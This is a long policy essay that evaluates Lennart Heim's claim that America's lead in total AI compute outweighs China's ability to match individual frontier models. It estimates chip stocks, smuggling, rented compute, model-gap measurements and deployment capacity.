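# Lennart Heim's argument that total compute is America's AI advantage over China

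## What Heim argued, and why a country with less compute can still match the best models

Lennart Heim is an AI policy researcher who studies compute, the computing power of the specialised chips that run AI. He led compute research at RAND, an American policy research institute, in 2025 and now works independently in Washington. His essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk on 29 April 2025, forecast that Chinese companies would probably match the best American AI models that year. Heim argued that this would matter less than it seemed because the United States owned far more AI chips, and he thought total compute would count for more than the quality of any single model. RAND republished the essay three days later as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*.

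AI companies use compute in two main ways, training and deployment. Training produces a model by running thousands of chips on one job for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Deployment means running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff, and every answer uses more chip time. Companies also need chips for the experiments that come before a big training run. Since October 2022, the US government has tried to limit China's compute with export controls, which restrict sending AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related services to China.

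In January 2025 those rules suddenly looked like a failure, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. R1 roughly equalled OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Alarmed investors sold American technology stocks, which lost $1 trillion in value, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. On a Just Security podcast in February, the host, Brianna Rosen, reported that the industry was calling R1's release AI's "Sputnik moment". Heim, a guest, complained that many people had concluded that compute no longer mattered.

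Most of Heim's answer predated R1. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from December 2024, Heim said that a country short of chips could still train a good model, but would run fewer experiments and perhaps serve one million users instead of ten million. Fewer users bring in less revenue to buy more chips. Heim also said that ten times the compute amounts to ten times as many AI "employees". In late January 2025, Heim and Sihao Huang replied to the DeepSeek coverage, arguing that export controls can more easily constrain a whole ecosystem than a single training run. Up to this point, Heim was mainly defending the controls against the charge that they had failed. The April essay added a dated forecast and a claim about what American leadership consists of. In May, Heim discussed the argument on a podcast with the technology writer Azeem Azhar.

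Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Chinese companies can match individual American models.
2. The United States has far more total compute, meaning all the AI computing power available to a country's companies and institutions for every use.
3. Total compute limits how widely a country can deploy AI, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many leading companies it can support.
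4. Deployment at scale decides economic and strategic advantage.
5. American policy should therefore protect and use the compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese total compute, and should not panic when a Chinese model draws level.

Heim's argument starts with a concession that China can match the best models, even though he put the US lead in compute at roughly ten to one. At first glance, a country with a tenth of the chips should build worse models.

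### One good product from a small factory

Heim explained this with an analogy to factories. A manufacturer with one production line can make a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but it can't make as many, try out as many new designs, or spread its fixed costs over as many sales. The flagship product represents a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time. Heim pointed out that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training such models, so a country with far less compute can match that amount by giving up other uses.

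Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country's chips can do 100 units of computation in three months and another's can do 10. Both countries can do a training run that needs 3 units, and the resulting models may be equally good. But the run takes 3 per cent of the first country's capacity and 30 per cent of the second's. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute for deployment. If both countries did the same, the first would have 20 to 40 units left for training and research, and the second would have 2 to 4, nearly all of which would go to a single 3-unit run.

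If the leading run instead needs 15 units of compute, the larger country can still complete it without taking any compute from deployment. The smaller country cannot finish it in three months. It would need four and a half months if it used all its chips for the run, and fifteen months at 3 units a quarter.

Heim therefore wrote that the controls might eventually "bite harder". Developers had gone from training on two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and if the trend continued, frontier runs would need more compute than China could set aside. China's weaker chips would make the shortfall worse. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would raise the electricity bill and make the engineering harder. The prediction depends on frontier runs growing faster than China's compute.

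DeepSeek's case fits the analogy fairly well. According to Heim and Huang, the company trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the first version of the export controls. The research group Epoch AI puts the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months on 2,000 chips. That is a small amount of compute, but it leaves out everything DeepSeek did before the final run. DeepSeek had also operated Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, reportedly had another of 50,000 H800s, and could rent more from cloud companies. Heim and Huang suspected that it had learned to use few chips by first experimenting with many. DeepSeek had more trouble serving the public. Soon after R1 came out, it stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number, which Heim took as a sign that it lacked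 the chips to meet demand.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company also needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and twice that again because it learned less from the same data, so four times as much in all. Heim and Huang quoted this as evidence that the controls hurt, but it is hard to reconcile with their explanation. In the invented example, a fourfold handicap turns a 3-unit run into a 12-unit run, which is more than the smaller country has. Either DeepSeek had overcome much of that handicap by the time of V3, or frontier runs were then so small relative to China's total compute that it had enough even for a run four times as large.

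### Why capabilities spread, and why leaders can stay ahead

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model of the process has two steps. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance *p*:

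*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ stands for how much computation a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ for how much performance a given amount of computation yields. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, for rich and poor developers alike, which is the performance effect. In the paper's worked example, the largest investor reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it a step later, and an individual a step after that, by which time the largest investor has advanced further.

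Both effects show up in Epoch AI's data on models up to December 2025. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 137 and took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth as many. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Epoch AI guesses that it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

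Taken strictly, this theory predicts that the country with less compute will trail the leader rather than match it. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a result that first took 15 units of compute would take 3 units 21 months later, so the smaller country in the example would trail by nearly two years. It could draw level if it used as much compute on its best run as the larger country does, which is the factory case, if progress hit a ceiling where extra compute adds little, or if it obtained capabilities it did not train from scratch, through published or stolen models. Pilz and colleagues discuss ceilings and leaks as exceptions to their rule.

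Outside estimates of the size of frontier training runs favour the factory case. GPT-5 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it, and Epoch AI guesses that its training run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be fairly modest. DeepSeek-V3's figures imply about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each H800 chip. At that rate, a run the size of GPT-5's would take 2,000 chips about three years, but 50,000 chips only about a month and a half. DeepSeek alone reportedly had a cluster of 50,000 chips by early 2025.

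If the guess is right, GPT-5 supports the first premise, and at least one leading company's frontier run in August 2025 was still small enough for China to match, so Heim's warning had not yet come true. Other companies used more compute, however. Epoch AI estimates 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, and speculatively 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though both models scored below GPT-5. Experiments also take compute. If companies find better algorithms by running hundreds of them, as Heim suggested in the December 2024 interview, then a country short of chips can have enough compute for the final run and still be late to find the algorithms it uses.

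### The forecast against the record

Heim's dated forecast failed on the measure best suited to checking it. That measure is the model gap, the time by which the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score on its index and found the last date when the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The best Chinese scores were about 145, compared with 147 for o3 and 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The margins of error are wide enough that a tie with o3 is possible, but a tie with Gemini 3 Pro is much less plausible.

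In November 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. Chinese developers did lead in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. *The ATOM Report* (2026) estimates that they overtook their American rivals in late 2024. But Heim's forecast was about American models in general, and the strongest of those were closed.

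Estimates for 2026 vary, and much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. The most fully documented estimate is from CAISI (2026), which evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Its comparison over time used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives the American model about twelve times better odds.

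On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about two months behind. V4 solved 97 per cent of the problems in one mathematics competition, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5, but scored 46 per cent against 79 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that developers cannot see in full beforehand. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, because developers can choose tests that flatter their models and train towards public ones. CAISI's parent department does favour the American side. The Commerce Secretary greeted an earlier DeepSeek evaluation with the words "American AI dominates", in a statement published by NIST. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which made it harder to pick ones that favoured American models.

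Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag in May 2026. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 analysis. The estimate covers models from any country, so it is only a rough proxy for the gap between China and the US, though nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight when Epoch AI last compared the two countries.

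Then, on 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat two American flagships, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, in a front-end coding comparison by the evaluator Arena. Broader comparisons were less favorable to K3. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind and guessed six. British and American testers found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

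Some analysts measure the gap as a percentage, and their figures suggest near-parity. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, as reported in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages can't be converted into months, because where the leading models already solve almost everything, a follower can be within three points of the leader and still many months behind, as V4 was in mathematics.

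Estimates published in the autumn again measured the gap in months, and again disagreed. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered a Mozilla report. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a possible lag of up to nine months. Excluding those that rest on a developer's own choice of tests, the estimates in months range from about four to nine. China had not matched the American frontier by late 2026, a year after Heim expected it to. If the controls had begun to constrain individual models more, one would expect the gap to widen, but these figures do not clearly show that.

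All of these comparisons use models that the public, or at least outside testers, can access. Heim and Huang objected in January 2025 that leading American companies keep their best capabilities private while Chinese companies publish theirs. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. So when R1 matched o1 in January, OpenAI already had a better model, and a comparison by release date missed about four months of its lead. The true model gap is therefore probably longer than the published one, but outsiders can't tell by how much, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models of their own.

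Chinese developers also have help that the factory analogy leaves out. One form is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The blogger thezvi considered K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as a possible reason for its weakness at hacking. Another is remote access, which means using rented chips over a network. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, and that a US agency began mapping the practice after K3 appeared. To the extent that Chinese models depend on the outputs of American models and on rented American chips, their closeness to the frontier is poor evidence of what China could do with its own compute.

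Heim's first premise holds in a weaker form, since Chinese companies stay within several months of the frontier with much less compute. More of them do so than one would expect from a country with so little compute. On the February 2025 podcast, Heim imagined China with one good model and America and its partners with five competitive companies. In November 2026, Gul counted three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens in China. Not all of those dozens are at the frontier, but a country as short of chips as Heim supposed should have trouble supporting so many, so it matters how short of chips China really is.

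## How large the compute gap is, and how it is counted

Heim gave three different figures for the American lead in compute in the spring of 2025. In the text of the RAND version of the essay, the ratio is roughly ten to one. A chart in the same essay shows the United States with 77 per cent and China with 12 per cent, or 6.4 to one. On the podcast with Azhar in May, Heim said the United States had eight times as much compute as China.

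Heim gives no source for the chart in his essay, but he had just co-written a paper on the same question. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used company announcements, older lists and web searches to find AI supercomputers running since 2019. They counted an installation if it was on one campus and, when it opened, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. They found about 500 and added up their performance by country. They estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. They thought the national shares were still roughly right, because they were consistent with other data, but warned that adding one site could change them. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, made up nearly a quarter of the American total.

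The paper contains three different ratios for March 2025. The United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power, the totals were 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, or 7.7 to one. The third ratio, "almost 9 times", appears in the text and matches neither pair of numbers.

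The difference between 5 and 7.7 comes from number formats. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with less precise 8-bit numbers. The national shares compare 16-bit speeds. For the H100-equivalents, the team took each chip's speed in the least precise format it could handle and divided it by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip without an 8-bit mode therefore counts for about half as much, and China evidently had more of these chips. Heim's three figures differ by about as much as the paper's, and none is precise enough to rule out the others.

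### Where China's chips come from

American companies report much of what they buy, but outsiders have to estimate China's compute from sales figures, indictments and guesses. The fullest estimate, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from early 2026, adds up four sources of supply.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
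| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the Chinese-designed total. Nearly half of the legal imports, by computing power, are H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy the export controls. The rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. Many are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. That seems too pessimistic, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

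In a companion article under the same title, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time raises that to 431,000, and training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino divided this by 0.2, assuming that only a fifth of the chips China has bought are working at any moment. Assuming a tenth would give 5.6 million, and three tenths 1.9 million. The two articles agree mainly because of the one-fifth assumption, so the match adds little confidence in the figure.

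Even so, the size of this stock helps to explain why China has so many AI developers. A cluster of 50,000 H800s, enough for a training run the size of GPT-5's, would use less than 2 per cent of it. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's whole supply was therefore perhaps 70 per cent of what those three companies had, which is small for a country but enough to support several serious competitors.

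Smuggling has received the closest study. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that smugglers diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these came from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for errors in the allegations, then assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the volume each sells, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate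 is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

### Chips owned, chips used and chips in one place

The compute ratio between two countries depends on whose chips are counted. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of them, or about 14.2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Including those chips changes the ratio a great deal.

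| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made by Huawei | 1.1 million | 13 to 1 |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 8 to 1 |
| The same, plus ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |

These ratios understate the American side, since they cover five companies and omit xAI, which had about as many chips as smugglers had brought into China. They also include some rented chips twice, under both the American owner and the Chinese user. If all the rented chips belonged to the five companies, subtracting them from the American total would lower the last ratio to 4.7. ChinaTalk's full range for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million, gives ratios from eight to one down to three to one.

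Heim's argument is about how many AI systems a country's companies can run, so the last row is the right measure. A company serving customers from a rented chip in Malaysia gets the same work out of it as the owner would. The first two rows matter more in a crisis, because the United States could cut off much of the rented supply. Counting chips by location would give another result, since American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not include such a count.

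These totals measure peak operations per second, which suits training better than deployment. When a model produces an answer, the chip often waits for data from memory, so the speed at which data arrives (memory bandwidth) can matter more. The H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power but high memory bandwidth, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably the better chip for serving users. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, and counting each as a full H100 would raise its total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100 equivalents.

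But the newest American chips also gain from a measure that accounts for bandwidth. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the peak computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6 times over the year, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. American companies probably got most of that growth, because they buy most of the newest chips. Weighting for bandwidth would therefore help China's older chips but might not narrow the gap for long.

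Counting only the largest sites favours the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reported from Epoch AI's data that China had three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. Comparing the largest sites matters for very large training runs but is a poor guide to total compute, because the sites in Epoch AI's dataset, including some under construction, had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute.

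### Two conversions from the essay

Heim wrote that Huawei had used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. He estimated that the 3 million dies were equivalent to about 1 million H100s.

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B is worth about 0.34 of an H100 and a 910C about 0.77. If every die ended up in a working chip, three million dies could make 3 million 910Bs, equal to 1.0 million H100s, or 1.5 million 910Cs, equal to 1.15 million H100s. Scaling up the supercomputer dataset to account for its low coverage gives an estimate of 550,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents for China's entire stock in March 2025. This one breach of the controls could therefore have supplied roughly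 as much compute as that entire stock, or more, although some of the dies were probably already part of it.

Many of them may never have become chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024, which would use 1.9 million dies. That leaves more than a million unaccounted for, even if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made none of the 1.9 million. Some dies may have failed during packaging, the step that joins them to memory, and others may still be waiting for that memory. By the same count, SMIC may have produced less than Huawei's sales imply, a possibility that Chris McGuire, a former US security official, raised in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire said a larger TSMC share would be an embarrassment for enforcement but good news, because it would mean China can make fewer chips itself.

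In his other conversion, Heim estimates that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200s would take perhaps 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s and an Ascend 910C about 0.77, so it would take about 325,000, slightly more than Heim's figure. McGuire put the gap between the two countries' best chips at around four to one, which would mean 400,000.

Both conversions compare the chips' rated speeds. McGuire thinks the 910C performs quite a bit worse in practice, and ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's software an open question. Connecting three times as many chips also takes more cables, switches and electricity, and each extra connection can slow the work or fail. McGuire said US government analysts ignored these losses in 2024 because they were hard to model and China might overcome them. Ignoring them would, if anything, overstate China's compute.

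Manufacturing losses are easier to quantify. McGuire generously assumed that 30 per cent of dies and 75 per cent of packaged chips work. On those figures, producing 300,000 working 910Cs takes 400,000 packaging attempts, which require 800,000 good dies (two per chip) and therefore about 2.7 million dies in all.

### Whether the gap has grown

America's lead is far larger in new production of computing power than in the existing stock. The US Commerce Department said that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while other analysts expected several times as many. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) used a deliberately high figure of 800,000 for 2025, rising to 4 million in 2027. Even so, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited estimates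 for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In those estimates, American production is 6.89 million B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and Huawei's is the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relies on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Huawei's domestic supply would raise that to only 11 per cent. China therefore cannot keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute steady with its own factories, and has to buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips.

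China's legal purchases of Nvidia chips have shrunk. Epoch AI reported that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them weakened models. The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, the month Heim's essay appeared. It lifted the ban in July, but China itself restricted imports. H200 sales, which the United States has since allowed, added nothing to these counts. The five big American owners increased their share of the world's compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies' share fell.

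Epoch AI's newest count also shows a large US lead. It uses customs records, since Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the compute, because its chips are weaker, so the US lead in compute is about seven to one. China's 10 per cent is double its share in the April ownership count, but the methods differ too much to conclude that its share rose. Other writers in late 2026 used similar ratios, with Parrack (2026) giving nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* and Dan Wang giving roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

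Smuggling narrows the gap. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the stock of smuggled chips in China roughly quadrupled during 2025, faster than the world's total grew. In December 2026 the chip research company SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) sets out some of the evidence. China's customs record where a server was made, while Taiwan's record where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The category includes ordinary servers, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI hardware. SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

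SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts can be converted to H100s using Colossus, which used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips of that generation, or 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1 million H100s. If SemiAnalysis means the power of the chips alone, the number is nearer 2 million, because a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents would be higher still. One to two million is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 through 2025, but the two are compatible if smuggling sped up in 2026. The trade figures are some evidence that it did. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion buys about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many in 2026 alone as Epoch AI estimates for all the years through 2025. SemiAnalysis relies on private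 data for the 1.5 gigawatts, and the public trade figures support only part of it.

One or two million smuggled chips would add a lot to China's supply but little to the world's, which had probably passed 30 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. The United States has several times China's compute on every count here, so Heim's second premise holds. The gap in chips owned has very probably grown since April 2025. It is unclear whether the gap in chips that Chinese companies can use has grown or shrunk, because nobody made a comparable estimate of rented chips in spring 2025. Heim told Time in January 2026 that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have" (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). He was speaking of AI progress and adoption in general, but his remark also applies to rented chips. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers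 what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

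## Whether more compute becomes economic and strategic advantage

Heim's third and fourth premises rest on a comparison of AI systems to remote office workers. He called these systems "virtual employees" in the RAND version of the essay. A country with ten times the compute could use about ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery and logistics to AI research. Heim expected this advantage to compound because their work would make the country's economy more productive and inventive.

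### Counting virtual employees

Heim did not write the comparison as a formula, but it amounts to this:

*W* = *C* × *d* ÷ *w*

*W* is the number of virtual employees a country can run at once, *C* its total compute, *d* the share of that compute it uses for deployment, and *w* the compute one employee needs. A tenfold lead in compute gives a tenfold lead in employees only if *d* and *w* are the same in both countries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and that an American virtual employee needs one unit.

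| Assumption | American employees | Chinese employees | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries deploy 60 per cent | 60 | 6 | 10 to 1 |
| China deploys 80 per cent | 60 | 8 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Chinese models also need half the compute per task | 60 | 16 | 3.75 to 1 |

Counting China's rented chips cuts America's compute lead to five to one, and the last figure then falls to about 1.9 to one. But the extra deployment leaves China with less compute for research. In the second row, China has 2 units left for training and experiments against America's 40, so the gap in research compute doubles to twenty to one.

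The 60 and 80 per cent figures are the ends of a range that Heim and Huang gave for AI companies in January 2025, without a source. Nick Corvino's estimates of Chinese demand imply a similar share, 77 per cent, though they include recommendation systems as well as chatbots. The two uses also overlap, because companies run finished models to produce training data for new ones, and Heim expected the distinction to become less clear.

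It is harder to check whether Chinese models need less compute per task. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that Chinese companies charge far less than their foreign competitors. Lower profit margins explain part of the difference. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated DeepSeek's gross margin at 45 per cent and Anthropic's at 65 per cent, as Bianews (鞭牛士, 2026) reported in *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元*. This means DeepSeek spends 55 cents to earn a dollar, and Anthropic spends 35. On those margins, DeepSeek spends less than Anthropic to run a task if it charges less than about 64 per cent of Anthropic's price. Some saving in compute is plausible, but the cheaper model may also do worse work, which the formula ignores because it counts a weak employee the same as a strong one. The best American models can do some tasks that the best Chinese models can't.

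Reasoning models such as R1 raise *w*. In the December 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Heim gave the example of a query that once took one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use those chips. Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need even more compute. Efficiency gains lower *w*, and Heim thought a task that once took 500 chip-hours might eventually take 100.

A tenfold rise in *w* cuts the number of virtual employees to a tenth in both countries, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The rise still matters because it makes chips scarce. If both countries had more chips than they had work for, the larger stock would bring no advantage.

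### Shortages and idle chips

For much of 2026, Chinese companies had more work than their chips could handle. In January Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, limited new sign-ups for its coding service to 20 per cent of existing levels, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. DeepSeek's service went down for nearly 12 hours in late March. In April Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package, and Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described similar limits at ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

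In July Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions days after it launched Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (TechNode, 2026) reports the company's explanation that requests in the first 48 hours had brought its chips close to their limit. DeepSeek's users faced new limits on conversations from 15 November, according to Caixin's Yang Zirui.

American companies ration their services too. In May Anthropic put its subscribers' use of outside agent tools on a separate credit meter, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Rationing shows that demand exceeds supply at the going price, but on its own it is weak evidence of which country is shorter of chips. Revenue is better evidence. Rhodium put the combined annual recurring revenue of seven leading Chinese developers at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what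 OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so the American companies hit their limits at a much higher volume of business. But Chinese prices are lower, so the gap in work done must be smaller than the gap in revenue.

Chinese deployment kept growing despite the shortage. China's National Data Administration counted about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), in *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%*. That is a roughly 1,400-fold increase in about two years, while American controls were in force.

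There is also evidence that China has spare chips. In the December 2024 interview, the historian Chris Miller said that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. He thought this might mean that China was not short of chips, or that demand was lower than expected. Later figures seem to support him. A Chinese government research institute found that the country's AI computing centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud put effective use at 30 per cent, based on his estimates that chips run at 60 per cent of their rated efficiency and carry half the load they could.

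Chinese newspapers attribute the coexistence of idle chips and a compute shortage to the kind of chips that stand idle. According to *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (Study Times 学习时报, 2026), local governments rushed to build computing centres before they had customers, and bought low-end and mid-range chips that cannot keep up with large models. The big internet companies run their own clusters at full load. Poor management and immature software also waste some good chips. One centre raised its utilisation above 80 per cent after the chipmaker's engineers tuned it, according to *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (Economic Daily 经济日报, 2026).

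The 36.8 per cent figure probably covers only part of China's compute. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, but Chinese companies own several times that many chips. If the count leaves out most private clusters, it overstates the waste.

Low rents in 2024 are therefore compatible with a shortage of chips good enough for frontier models. This supports Heim's third premise, because China's total compute overstates what its leading companies can use. It also means that export controls are only one cause of the shortage, and that China could relieve some of it without importing any chips.

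### The feedback loop

Heim argued in the same interview that a chip shortage makes itself worse. A company with fewer users earns less to spend on chips and collects less training data. With fewer chips, it also has fewer AI agents to help its engineers, which slows research. For a company with more chips, these effects work in reverse.

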